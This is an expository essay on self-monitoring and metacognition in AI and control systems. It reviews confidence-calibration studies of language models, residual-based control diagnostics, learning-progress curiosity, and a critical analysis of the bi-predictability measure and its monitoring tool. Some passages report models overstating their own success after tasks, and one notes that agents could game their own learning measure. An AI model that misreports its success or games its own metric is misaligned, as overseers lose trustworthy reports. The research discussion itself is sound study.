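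Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, in at least 10,000 trials for each model and task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

A popular measure of sensitivity that doesn't correct for skill mostly rose and fell with $d'$. It ranked DeepSeek on one task above Mistral on another, while the M-ratio ranked them the other way around, so the correction matters. These scores are fairly good, but every trial was a new conversation with no feedback. The experiment tested the models' confidence, not whether they could detect a drop in their performance or measure the effect of learning.

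### Self-assessment in language models

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that training can make a model's confidence much more accurate but may not teach the model to recognise its mistakes. They trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04. Afterwards, it was 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data.

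They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, a measure of how often a model would give the same answer again. For a question with $M$ options, it is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0. On medical questions about new topics, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency but only 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic, where the new topics were close to the old ones, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. Away from familiar material, the models had mostly learned to predict whether they would give the same answer again. This is a bad guide to mistakes that a system makes consistently, such as the greenhouse controller's two-degree shortfall every hour.

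Those models received no feedback on their answers during the tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. The model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the contracts were chosen so that a model could complete half of them on average. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context throughout a sequence.

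By the ninth contract, every model's average prediction of its own success was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. The experiment comes close to testing whether models can monitor their own learning, but the models estimated whether they could do a task, not whether they were improving. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before stating its confidence.

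In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call as they worked through 499 software problems. This partly tests whether a model can detect that its work is going badly. All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. These models are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

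AI systems can also be overconfident after they finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated after finishing its tasks that it had succeeded in 77% of them, but its actual success rate was 22%.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward an agent when its confidence matched the eventual outcome. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but there was little evidence that it could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its predictions are still useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person. But they don't show whether the agent is learning to do the tasks, because it could predict all its failures and keep failing the same tasks.

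### Detecting trouble in a control loop

Control engineers often look for patterns in residuals, the differences between what a model predicted and what happened. If the model has captured everything predictable, the residuals are white, meaning that earlier ones provide no help in predicting later ones. A simple test calculates the correlation between each residual and the one before it:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_t e_t\, e_{t-1}}{\sum_t e_t^2}$$

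Here $e_t$ is the residual in hour $t$, and we assume the average residual is zero. With 100 white residuals, $r_1$ should usually be between −0.2 and 0.2.

With the faulty timer, the errors alternate between 1.33 and −1.33 °C, so $r_1$ is almost exactly −1, and the controller could detect from its own records that something is wrong. But a controller that keeps $b$ at 0.2 also has alternating residuals and an $r_1$ of about −1. The test can show that there is a pattern left to learn, but not that the current learning rule is making things worse.

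Now suppose there is no timer, and the wind opens or shuts the vent at random each hour with equal probability. The controller that keeps $b$ at 0.2 still misses by 1.0 °C, but its residuals are white because the wind is unpredictable. The learner's typical error is about 1.15 °C, and its $r_1$ is −0.25. This time the learning rule causes the pattern, because it responds to every gust as if it were a lasting change.

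The chemical engineer Thomas Harris proposed a way to judge a control loop from ordinary operating data in 1989. Every loop has a delay before an action affects the measurement, and feedback can't remove a disturbance that arrives during that delay. Harris showed how to estimate the variance that would remain under the best possible feedback controller. One common version of his index divides this by the actual variance:

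$$\eta = \frac{\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}$$

A value of 1 means no feedback controller could make the output steadier, and a value near 0 means a better controller could make it much steadier. In the random wind, the fixed controller scores 1 and the learner scores 0.75. With the timer, both score 0, because a controller that detected the alternation could remove the error completely.

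The Harris index therefore measures how far a controller is from the best possible one. In the random wind, the index is enough to rank a learner against a fixed controller, but with the timer an engineer also needs to compare their errors directly. When an engineer calculates the index, that is monitoring but not self-monitoring. Hafez and his co-authors propose an automatic monitor, the Information Digital Twin, that tracks bi-predictability instead.

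Adaptive controllers especially need this kind of check. Around 1980, researchers proved that several designs would remain stable, but the proofs assumed that the controller's equation had the right form. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a machine that took about a second to respond but also had some much faster behaviour that the controller's equation left out. The machine was stable when the feedback gain (how strongly the controller responds to an error) was fixed below about 17.

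In the next test, the adaptive controller had a constant target and a small oscillation in its measurements. The controller couldn't remove the oscillation, so it kept adjusting its gain. For a while the output looked acceptable, but the gain eventually drifted past the limit and the system became unstable.

Åström replied in 1983 that a constant target provides too little variation to learn from, as in the settled greenhouse. Engineers now use several safeguards, such as limiting how far the estimates can move or pausing learning when the error is small enough to be noise. These help, but they rely on an engineer knowing the right limits in advance.

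The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's MH-96 controller was meant to work in both thin and dense air, so it raised its gain until it detected a slight oscillation and lowered the gain if the oscillation grew.

During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. Adams misread an instrument and let the plane turn away from its direction of flight, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate and failed to reduce its gain as the air became denser. The plane pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke apart.

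The accident board concluded that Adams lost control because of distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. It blamed the adaptive controller for the break-up that followed. Its two main recommendations, a heading display for the ground crew and medical tests for pilots prone to vertigo, did not concern the controller. The accident is therefore weak evidence that adaptive control caused the original emergency, but good evidence that an adjustment rule can fail in conditions its designers didn't expect. The MH-96 adjusted its gain in response to oscillation but had no separate check on whether those adjustments were helping.

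### Learning progress

AI researchers arrived at the third kind of monitoring while trying to make agents curious. In many tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent gets almost no guidance from them. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that an agent could also reward itself for prediction errors, so that it would seek out what it couldn't yet predict. But such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next image. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution, from Schmidhuber and later from Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time.

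This reduction in error is called learning progress. If the vent stays open, the greenhouse controller's error keeps shrinking, so it makes progress until there is little left to learn. If the wind moves the vent at random, the error stays high and the controller makes no progress. A controller that looks for large errors would study the wind forever, while one that looks for progress would soon move on. The second controller resembles Metcalfe and Kornell's student, who stops studying when she is no longer making progress.

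The main difficulty, according to *Subjective functions* (2025), is that errors in raw sensory data can be very noisy. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried to deal with this by training a second network to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

$$r = \text{expected error before the update} - \text{error now}$$

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. They use an expected error because a comparison with a single earlier version of the model can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

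The first test of the learning-progress reward used pictures of handwritten digits. One picture was always followed by an identical picture, and another by a random digit. The reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. A competing method designed to ignore noise took about 400 steps and temporarily gave higher rewards to the random digits. A third method, which rewards unfamiliar images, never stopped giving them higher rewards.

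They also tested exploration in a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible situations that some of the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent rewarded | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
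| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, for features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress clearly beat prediction error when there was noise, but its lead over disagreement between models was small compared with the variation between runs. When there was no noise, four other methods explored more than learning progress did. Ignoring noise therefore seems to reduce exploration in predictable surroundings.

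This measure has another limitation, because the second network learns from past errors. In the greenhouse during the storm, the predicted and actual errors would both be 0.2 °C, so the measure would show no progress even though the controller would soon fail if it stopped learning. Learning progress is a good way to choose what to study next when the world is stable, but it is less reliable for checking whether a system still needs to learn as conditions change.

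*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied learning progress to a small language model trained with reinforcement learning in a text game. The goals ranged from picking up an object to growing plants and animals. About 80% of the 25,000 goals were impossible, usually because something necessary was missing, such as water for a plant. The model had to find out which goals were worth practising.

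A second copy of the language model learned to estimate the agent's chance of success, $C(g)$, at each goal $g$. MAGELLAN then compared the current estimate with that of an earlier version:

$$\text{learning progress} = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The agent usually chose goals to practise in proportion to this number, and sometimes chose one at random. Because the estimator used the text of the goals, practice at growing one plant could also change its estimates for similar plants.

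MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach 90% success in every category of goal within 500,000 attempts. A method that tracked each goal separately never mastered the hardest category, growing carnivores. A method that was given the categories by the researchers learned faster than MAGELLAN, partly because it could discard all the impossible goals as a group.

This is the only language-model experiment discussed here in which the system measured its own learning. It also acted on the measurement, which is an example of meta-control. But the formula counts declines as well as improvements, so a goal that the agent is forgetting can score as high as one it is mastering. This makes sense for choosing what to practise, since forgotten skills need practice too, but it is less useful for deciding whether the learning rule itself is doing harm.

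### Who decides how the system learns

In MAGELLAN, the researchers chose the measure of progress, the rule for picking goals and the learning algorithm, and the agent couldn't revise any of them. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that this is typical. Liu and van der Schaar found that self-improving agents relied mainly on fixed loops designed by people, and that few, if any, changed how they learned as conditions changed.

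They describe three parts of metacognitive learning, using the example of an athlete taking up a new sport. Metacognitive knowledge is the athlete's understanding of her own abilities, the demands of the sport and the available ways to train. Planning is deciding what to practise and how. Evaluation, which the greenhouse learner lacks, is checking whether the training works and changing the plan if it doesn't, for example by hiring a coach when practising alone stops helping.

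Liu and van der Schaar compared three systems. STaR aims to improve a language model's reasoning by training it on its own solutions that led to correct answers. People designed the whole procedure, and the model doesn't check its own progress. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task, but it always learns in the same way. In Generative Agents, simulated characters reflect on their experiences and change their later plans, although they aren't mainly trying to get better at solving problems.

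Liu and van der Schaar argue that whether an agent's monitoring is its own depends on who makes the decisions during learning, even though people program every agent. This seems right, and it fits the greenhouse example, where a controller that tests its own residuals is monitoring itself even though an engineer wrote the test. By this standard, MAGELLAN monitors its own progress and chooses what to practice, but it doesn't choose how to learn.

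Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed learning loops to fail in two situations. A loop may not suit a new kind of task. For example, a procedure that depends on checking final answers may not work on tasks without clear answers. A loop may also stop suiting the agent as the agent improves. A model that marks its own work may become better at producing solutions than at judging them, and further training on its own marks then achieves less. Both failures are plausible, but there is little evidence that agents do better when they control more of their own learning. Voyager outperformed a curriculum designed by experts, but Liu and van der Schaar call their case studies preliminary and say the idea needs systematic testing.

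Giving an agent full control also has risks. It could get stuck in a loop without improving, or find ways to score well on its own measure without getting better at anything useful. Liu and van der Schaar therefore suggest that people and agents share the work. People could set the goals and safety limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over more decisions as the agent proves reliable.

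## Bi-predictability, a proposed measure of agency and intelligence

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez and his co-authors proposed bi-predictability, or $P$, a single number that can be calculated for any interaction loop, whether it involves a robot, a chatbot or a swinging pendulum. An observer needs only a record of observations, actions and outcomes, and doesn't have to see inside the system or know its rewards. By contrast, MAGELLAN's measure of progress needs goals that an agent can reach or miss, and the Harris index needs a quantity that a controller should hold steady. The paper also uses $P$ in its formal definitions of agency and intelligence.

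The lamp and greenhouse examples that follow are not from their papers, and neither are the calculations that check their claims.

### One number for the whole loop

With $S$ for the observation, $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the outcome, the definition is

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

The numerator is the number of bits that the observation and action together provide about the outcome. The denominator is the sum of the separate uncertainties in the observation, action and outcome. $P$ is therefore the share of the loop's total uncertainty that turns into predictability.

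For example, a lamp with a push button might be on half the time, with someone pressing the button at random half the time. The observation, the action and the outcome each have an entropy of one bit, for a total of three bits. Whether the lamp was on and whether the person pressed the button together determine whether it is on now, so the mutual information is one bit and $P$ is 1/3.

The forward uncertainty, $H_f = H(S' \mid S,A)$, is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the observation and action are known. The backward uncertainty, $H_b = H(S,A \mid S')$, is the uncertainty about the observation and action that remains once the outcome is known. For the lamp, $H_f$ is zero. $H_b$ is one bit, because a lamp that is on now was either already on and left alone, or off until someone pressed the button.

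Hafez and his co-authors call the difference between the two the predictability asymmetry:

$$\Delta H = H_f - H_b$$

If $P$ falls, $\Delta H$ is meant to show whether the environment has become harder to predict or the agent's different actions have become harder to tell apart. To test this with the lamp, suppose a wiring fault leaves it in the wrong state one time in ten.

| | Working lamp | Faulty lamp |
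|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| $H_f$ | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| $H_b$ | 1 bit | 1.47 bits |
| $\Delta H$ | −1 bit | −1 bit |

The fault changes $P$ but not $\Delta H$, even though it is entirely in the environment. $\Delta H$ stays the same because the loss of mutual information raises both uncertainties by the same amount.

### Why P cannot exceed one half

The proof of the upper limit is short. The observation and action cannot provide more information about the outcome than the outcome contains, so the numerator is at most $H(S')$. It is also at most $H(S,A)$, which is never more than $H(S)+H(A)$. The numerator is therefore no larger than the smaller of two numbers, $H(S)+H(A)$ and $H(S')$, whose sum is the denominator. The smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so

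$$P \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For quantum systems, the corresponding ratio can reach 1, when two particles are maximally entangled.

The first version of the paper also claims that introducing an action makes the limit of 1/2 unattainable, since agents "trade maximal predictability for the ability to act". This is not true in general. Let $S$ and $A$ be two independent fair coin tosses, and let the outcome be a display that shows both results. The entropies of $S$, $A$ and the display are 1, 1 and 2 bits, and the mutual information between the two tosses and the display is 2 bits. $P$ is therefore 2/4, the maximum, even though the action affects the display.

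What does lower the limit is a dependence between the action and the observation. If the two share information, then $H(S,A)$ is smaller than $H(S)+H(A)$ by $I(S;A)$, and repeating the proof with that correction gives

$$P \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{I(S;A)}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}\right)$$

If the action copies a one-bit observation and the outcome also has one bit, for example, $P$ cannot exceed 1/3. The revised abstract of *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* makes this narrower claim, attributing the lower maximum to "responsive action" and calling the loss an informational agency penalty. The later version of the companion paper on reinforcement learning also attributes the lower maximum to responsiveness.

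There is a good defence of the original claim, though. The display has twice as much entropy as the observation before it, and a loop cannot keep doubling its entropy. If the outcome becomes the next observation and the loop's statistics stay constant, $H(S')$ equals $H(S)$, and then

$$P \le \frac{H(S)}{2H(S)+H(A)}$$

This limit is below 1/2 whenever the actions vary. So in a steady loop, acting lowers the limit, even if the actions are random and respond to nothing. If the three entropies are equal, the limit is 1/3 for any agent.

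### Three conditions for agency

The paper counts a system as an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. Choice, $H(A \mid S) > 0$: the observation does not completely determine the action.
2. Effect, $I(A;S' \mid S) > 0$: the action provides information about the outcome that the observation doesn't.
3. Asymmetry, $|\Delta H| > 0$: forward and backward uncertainty differ.

In a steady loop, the third condition repeats the first. The mutual information cancels when one uncertainty is subtracted from the other, which leaves

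$$\Delta H = H(S') - H(S,A) = H(S') - H(S) - H(A \mid S)$$

When $H(S')$ equals $H(S)$, $\Delta H$ equals $-H(A \mid S)$. It then depends only on how much the button presses vary, so the lamp's fault had no effect on it.

The second condition also implies the first, because an action can't provide more new information than it contains, so $I(A;S' \mid S)$ is at most $H(A \mid S)$. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, a later paper from the same group (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026), states this bound and also states that the two entropies are equal when the statistics are constant. In a loop with constant statistics, a system that meets the second condition therefore meets the other two.

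The researchers could reply that they present asymmetry as a diagnostic sign and only choice and effect as structural, and that a failing loop is not steady. But this helps only a little. In a recording of a robot, the outcomes are the observations shifted by one step, so the two series contain the same entries except for the first observation and the last outcome. Their entropies therefore stay almost equal even while the robot is failing.

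A harder problem is that a system can meet the conditions without acting on predictions, even though the first version defined agency as acting on predictions. Suppose a coin toss sets a lamp at every step, heads for on and tails for off. The toss is the action, and it doesn't depend on the lamp's current state, so there is choice. The toss fixes the next state, so there is effect. $H_f$ is zero and $H_b$ is one bit, so there is asymmetry. The coin and lamp therefore count as an agent, with a $P$ of 1/3, although they predict nothing.

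The greenhouse planner acts on predictions but fails all three conditions because it always applies the same heat at the same temperatures. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position also fails them. The paper's evidence that language models have choice is that they sample their words at a temperature above zero (temperature is the setting that controls how random the output is). At a temperature of zero, the same model with the same knowledge would no longer count as an agent.

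The revised definition, the capacity to choose actions that affect outcomes, deals with half of this problem. It no longer mentions prediction, so the coin-driven lamp is a counterexample only if a coin toss isn't a choice. The planner could pass if $S$ left out something that affects its decisions, such as a target that the gardener keeps changing. But the paper describes $S$ as "the information it uses to act", which would include the target. If observers may leave things out, whether a system is an agent depends on what they chose to record. Floridi and Sanders accept that conclusion, but it is awkward for a measure that is supposed to be intrinsic to the interaction.

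### The Information Digital Twin

To track $P$ in a working system, Hafez and his co-authors designed the Information Digital Twin (IDT), a program that runs beside the agent and receives copies of everything the agent observes and does. It has three stages:

1. Calculate $P$, $H_f$, $H_b$ and $\Delta H$ from the latest stretch of the interaction.
2. Raise an alarm if any of them leaves its normal range.
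3. Correct the interaction, for example by holding the agent's actions steady or filtering its inputs, without retraining the agent.

The paper tests an alarm. It specifies the third stage but does not test it, and it leaves for future work the rules that would turn an alarm into a correction.

They compare the design with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Branching nerve fibres bring it copies of both sensory signals and motor commands, and it regulates how signals pass to and from the cortex according to their statistics, such as strength and synchrony, rather than their meaning. The researchers do not claim that the thalamus is an IDT. The comparison makes it plausible that a system can monitor copies of its own signals while something else does the controlling, but it is not evidence that $P$ is the right thing to calculate from those copies.

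### The pendulum test

The first test used a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic but fully determined by physics, and nobody acts on it, so the formula has no $A$. Hafez and his co-authors predicted that $P$ would be close to 1/2 and $\Delta H$ close to zero. Over two batches of 300 simulations, $P$ averaged 0.476 and 0.473, and $\Delta H$ was within a thousandth of a bit of zero. $P$ was no lower in the more chaotic runs.

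The results fit the theory, but they could hardly have failed to. The limit of 1/2 is a theorem about any table of counts, so no measurement could exceed it. With no action, $\Delta H$ is $H(S')-H(S)$, the difference in entropy between a series and the same series one step later, so it would be close to zero for stock prices too.

A value near 1/2 also doesn't require deterministic motion. The researchers sampled the pendulum a thousand times a second and sorted its positions and speeds into bins, so it would have stayed in the same bin from one step to the next most of the time. A quantity that can take twelve values, and jumps to a random different one once every fifty steps on average, has a $P$ of 0.47, even though nobody can predict its jumps. The main requirement is that the quantity changes slowly compared with how often it is sampled.

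### The simulated runner

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is a standard test for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained 21 agents, 10 with PPO and 11 with Soft Actor-Critic, another common algorithm, and then froze their policies. Each trial lasted 50 episodes, or 50,000 steps. The IDT calculated its four quantities over 300-step windows, each starting 50 steps after the previous one.

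Under normal conditions, $P$ was 0.33 ± 0.02 and $\Delta H$ was −0.56 ± 0.22. *Beyond Reward* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026), the first version of the companion paper, attributed the gap between 0.33 and 0.5 to the selection of actions.

A simpler explanation is that the windows were too short. The runner has 17 observation variables, and the researchers sorted each into three bins, so there are $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, possible observations. Its six motors allow $3^6 = 729$ possible actions. Each window contains only 300 samples. An entropy estimated directly from 300 samples can't be more than

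$$\log_2 300 \approx 8.2 \text{ bits}$$

and it reaches this value when all the samples are different. If every observation, every action and every outcome in the window is different from the others of its kind, all three entropies are 8.2 bits. So are the entropies of their combinations, because no combination occurs twice either. The estimate becomes

$$P = \frac{8.2 + 8.2 - 8.2}{8.2 + 8.2 + 8.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

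and this would happen whatever the runner did. Pure noise, with every bin equally likely, would score about 0.34 because a few of the 729 actions would repeat by chance.

Whether this happened depends on how the researchers combined the variables. They grouped them by body part (front leg, back leg and torso) and joined the bins in each group into composite symbols. If they also joined the groups, the numbers above apply. If they treated each leg separately, each leg would have six observation variables and three motors, which still makes 19,683 possible pairs of observation and action for 300 samples. Random numbers would then give a $P$ of about 0.38. In either case, random numbers would produce a $P$ at least as high as the trained agents did.

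The saturation was not complete, because complete saturation would also make $\Delta H$ zero. A value of −0.56 means that some observations repeated within a window. The researchers were aware of the danger and rejected four bins per variable because the entropy estimates became unreliable. They say that the estimates with three bins are reliable.

Their strongest reply is that the pendulum, also measured with bins and short windows, came out near 0.48, so a shared bias cannot explain the difference. But the pendulum formula has two entropies in the denominator instead of three, and complete saturation would make it 8.2/16.4, or 1/2, so the same bias would produce a similar difference between the two systems. The published pendulum figures, however, imply entropies of only about 2.4 and 3.6 bits, so saturation was probably not the cause there. The dialogue experiments, which used a different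 estimation method, gave a $P$ of about 0.28, which differs from the saturation value of 1/3.

Shuffling the outcomes within each window would help test whether $P$ reflects agency. This destroys any real connection between what the runner did and what followed, so $P$ should drop sharply. If it stayed near 0.33, that value would not be evidence of agency.

### Disturbances that the reward missed

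At episode 15 of each trial, the researchers disturbed the runner in one of eight ways. They added noise to its actions (at 1%, 3% or 4%) or its observations (1% or 3%), pushed its torso with a force of 5 or 10 newtons, or increased gravity by 10%. A disturbance counted as detected if a signal moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes. They applied the same rule to the reward.

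| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| IDT (any of the four below) | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ | 73.2% | 74 |
| $H_f$ | 70.8% | 69 |
| $H_b$ | 69.6% | 75 |
| $\Delta H$ | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

This is the best evidence for the proposal, and it doesn't depend on what $P$ means. Even if the estimates mostly reflect how often the same combinations recur within a window, a disturbed runner could repeat itself more or less often than before, and the IDT would detect the change. The paper's claim that disruption is detectable "immediately" is too strong, though, since 42 windows is 2,100 steps, or slightly more than two episodes.

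In the headline comparison of 89.3% with 44.0%, the IDT has four signals that can raise an alarm, while the reward monitor has one. More signals also raise more false alarms, and neither paper reports how many there were. Each trial has room for about 120 non-overlapping windows after the disturbance. When nothing is wrong, a normally distributed signal goes beyond three standard deviations in 0.27% of windows. By a rough calculation, one such signal would raise a false alarm in about 28% of trials, and four independent signals would do so in about 73%.

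The true rates could be higher or lower. The four signals are closely related, which reduces the chance that at least one of them will go off, but the overlapping windows give them more chances to do so. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separately measure false alarms on undisturbed runs, and say that the 14 calm episodes provide an implicit check. But they used those episodes to set the thresholds, so the episodes can't provide an independent test of them.

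Two of the published results suggest that the detections were not mainly chance. Each of the four signals on its own detected about 70% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for the reward, so the difference does not come from using more signals. The alarms also typically came 42 windows after the disturbance, whereas under the assumptions of the rough calculation, a typical false alarm from four signals would come after about 250.

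The paper is also inconsistent about the number of agents. It reports that five of the 21 were excluded from the detection results because their rewards were unstable before the disturbance. Yet it also reports 168 trials, which is 21 agents times eight disturbances, and the percentages match whole numbers of trials out of 168 (150 and 74) but not out of 128, the total for 16 agents. The five unstable agents therefore seem to be in the results. Including them would make the reward look worse as a detector, because an unstable baseline makes its threshold harder to cross. Even in the most extreme case, though, removing them would raise the reward's detection rate only to 58% and lower the IDT's only to 86%, so the IDT would keep a large lead.

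### Dialogues between language models

To test $P$ on language, the researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play a student in long conversations with three teachers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model. The conversations totaled 4,574 turns. $S$ was the conversation so far, $A$ was the student's reply, and $S'$ was the teacher's next message. The calculations used only how often each token occurred.

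In some conversations, the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks, such as one about yesterday's sandwich. They made five insertions, 15 turns apart, after 30 normal turns. $P$ changed after every insertion, usually dropping sharply and occasionally spiking. Two existing methods also detected every insertion, one by comparing the meaning of sentences numerically and the other by using another language model to judge the conversation. $P$ correlated with the first method's scores in 29 of 34 conditions but with the judge's scores in only 15, and the researchers conclude that $P$ mainly tracks the structure of a conversation rather than its quality.

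$P$ is cheaper to use here than a judge. *Bi-Predictability*, a preprint about the same approach, points out that judges are expensive and work after the fact, while token counts are available at every turn. But detecting these insertions is an easy test, because the researchers changed the teacher's words, which are one of the three inputs to the formula. A much simpler statistic, such as the share of new words, might detect the sandwich just as reliably.

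Mutual information is calculated from paired observations, such as the results of two coins in the same toss. Separate counts of the tokens in a context and in a reply don't show which tokens belong together, so the result depends on a pairing rule, which the paper's formulas don't supply. The negative $\Delta H$ in these dialogues, which the paper cites as evidence of agency, may arise simply because a context of thousands of words has a more varied vocabulary than the short message that follows it.

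### Three conditions for intelligence

The first version of the theory also formally defines its three extra requirements for intelligence. Learning means increasing the mutual information $I(S,A;S')$, and self-monitoring means measuring and regulating $P$. Adaptation means expanding or reorganizing the sets of possible observations, actions and outcomes.

The requirement for learning conflicts with good control. In the greenhouse with the faulty timer, the controller that learns does worse than one that keeps $b$ at 0.2, but learning gives it a higher $P$. The controller that doesn't learn applies the same heat every hour, so its $P$ is zero. The learner's heat setting and the final temperature alternate together, so the action identifies the outcome perfectly. This raises the mutual information to one bit and $P$ to 1/2, the highest possible value.

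Success can also reduce $P$. Suppose the weather varies and a controller adjusts the heat so well that every hour ends at exactly 20 °C. The outcome then has no entropy, so $P$ is zero, even though the controller would be optimal by Conant and Ashby's criterion.

To address this, the researchers specify in their table that mutual information should increase "towards objective", so an increase that hurts performance would not count. The IDT also treats a change in $P$ in either direction as a warning, rather than treating high values as good. This is reasonable for an alarm, but it means that $P$ alone cannot show whether learning works, and someone still has to measure performance. The experiments didn't test using $P$ to assess learning either, because the runners' policies were frozen throughout.

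The paper concludes that current AI has agency and can learn but lacks self-monitoring and adaptation. As stated, the negative conclusion about self-monitoring is close to true by definition. The criterion in the paper's tables is whether the system "computes P from own stream", and the evidence listed for both kinds of system is that they don't compute $P$ internally. Almost nothing could have met this criterion, because Hafez and his co-authors had only just proposed $P$. MAGELLAN measures its own learning progress but fails because it calculates a different number. An IDT attached to the coin-driven lamp would at least do the required measuring.

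The best reply is in the revised abstract, which requires a system to monitor whether its interaction is getting worse and to adapt when it is. That requirement doesn't mention $P$, so one could test whether a system meets it. The researchers can also argue that their criterion stands for something real, because a system that watched only its reward would have missed more than half of the disturbances. That is a good reason to watch more than the reward, but not to insist on one particular formula. The verdict on adaptation is less circular, because it rests on the fact that designers fix what these systems can observe and do, which doesn't depend on $P$.

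### What the same researchers did next

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated any of these results. The researchers cite studies in robotics, dialogue and image recognition as support for each other, but the same small group produced all of these studies.

The group has since changed its methods. The September 2026 version of *Toward Measuring Structural Drift* analyses dialogues without using $P$ or the IDT. It measures instead how much of the remaining uncertainty about the next message is resolved by the one just sent:

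$$\varepsilon_A = \frac{I(A;S' \mid S)}{H(S' \mid S)}$$

Here the researchers took several steps that would have strengthened the earlier work. They sorted whole messages into two to four types, so that each turn supplied a proper triple of $S$, $A$ and $S'$. They corrected the entropies for small samples and required about three samples for every combination that occurred. By that standard, a 300-step window could contain at most 100 combinations. They also compared each result with shuffled data and treated it as inconclusive if it did not differ clearly. Of 58 conversations between a person and a language model, only 25 gave a clear result for one side's messages and 36 for the other's.

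When Hafez and colleagues replaced messages with others from elsewhere in the same conversation, the measured contribution fell by 87% to 92%. So the measure depends on which message follows which, at least in the few long records they tested. All 58 conversations involved the same person, one of the paper's authors. Hafez and colleagues say they have not evaluated a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and that the paper "does not provide a validated prospective detector".

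The new measure is better founded than $P$, but like $P$, it does not measure agency in the sense of acting on predictions. The lamp controlled by a coin toss would score a perfect 1, and the greenhouse planner would score 0 whenever its score is defined.

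## Changing what a system observes and controls

When the wind opens and shuts the greenhouse vent at random, the best the controller can do is keep $b$ at 0.2 and miss by one degree every hour. It observes only the two temperatures, which are the same at the start of every hour, so it cannot tell whether the vent is open.

A system can learn to correct a failure only if its observations contain the information it needs. More data would not help the controller here, because each hour the vent's position adds one bit of uncertainty to the outcome, and the controller's records contain no information about that bit. The faulty timer is different because the vent's next position can be predicted from its last one.

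Now suppose the controller starts reading a sensor that shows the vent's position at the start of each hour. It keeps two estimates of $b$, one for an open vent and one for a shut vent, and both start at 0.2. After each hour it moves the estimate it has just used halfway to the observed value, as before. With the faulty timer, this happens:

| Hour | Vent | Estimate used | Heat applied (units) | Final temperature | Error |
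|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | 0.2 | 2 | 19 °C | 1 °C |
| 2 | Shut | 0.2 | 2 | 21 °C | −1 °C |
| 3 | Open | 0.25 | 2.25 | 19.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 4 | Shut | 0.15 | 1.75 | 20.5 °C | −0.5 °C |
| 5 | Open | 0.275 | 2.38 | 19.75 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 6 | Shut | 0.125 | 1.63 | 20.25 °C | −0.25 °C |

Both errors halve each time, shrinking towards zero. They would do the same in the random wind, but in a less regular order. The step size and rule are the same ones that failed before. But the sensor would have been useless if the controller had kept a single value of $b$, so a controller may also need to change its world model to use a new observation.

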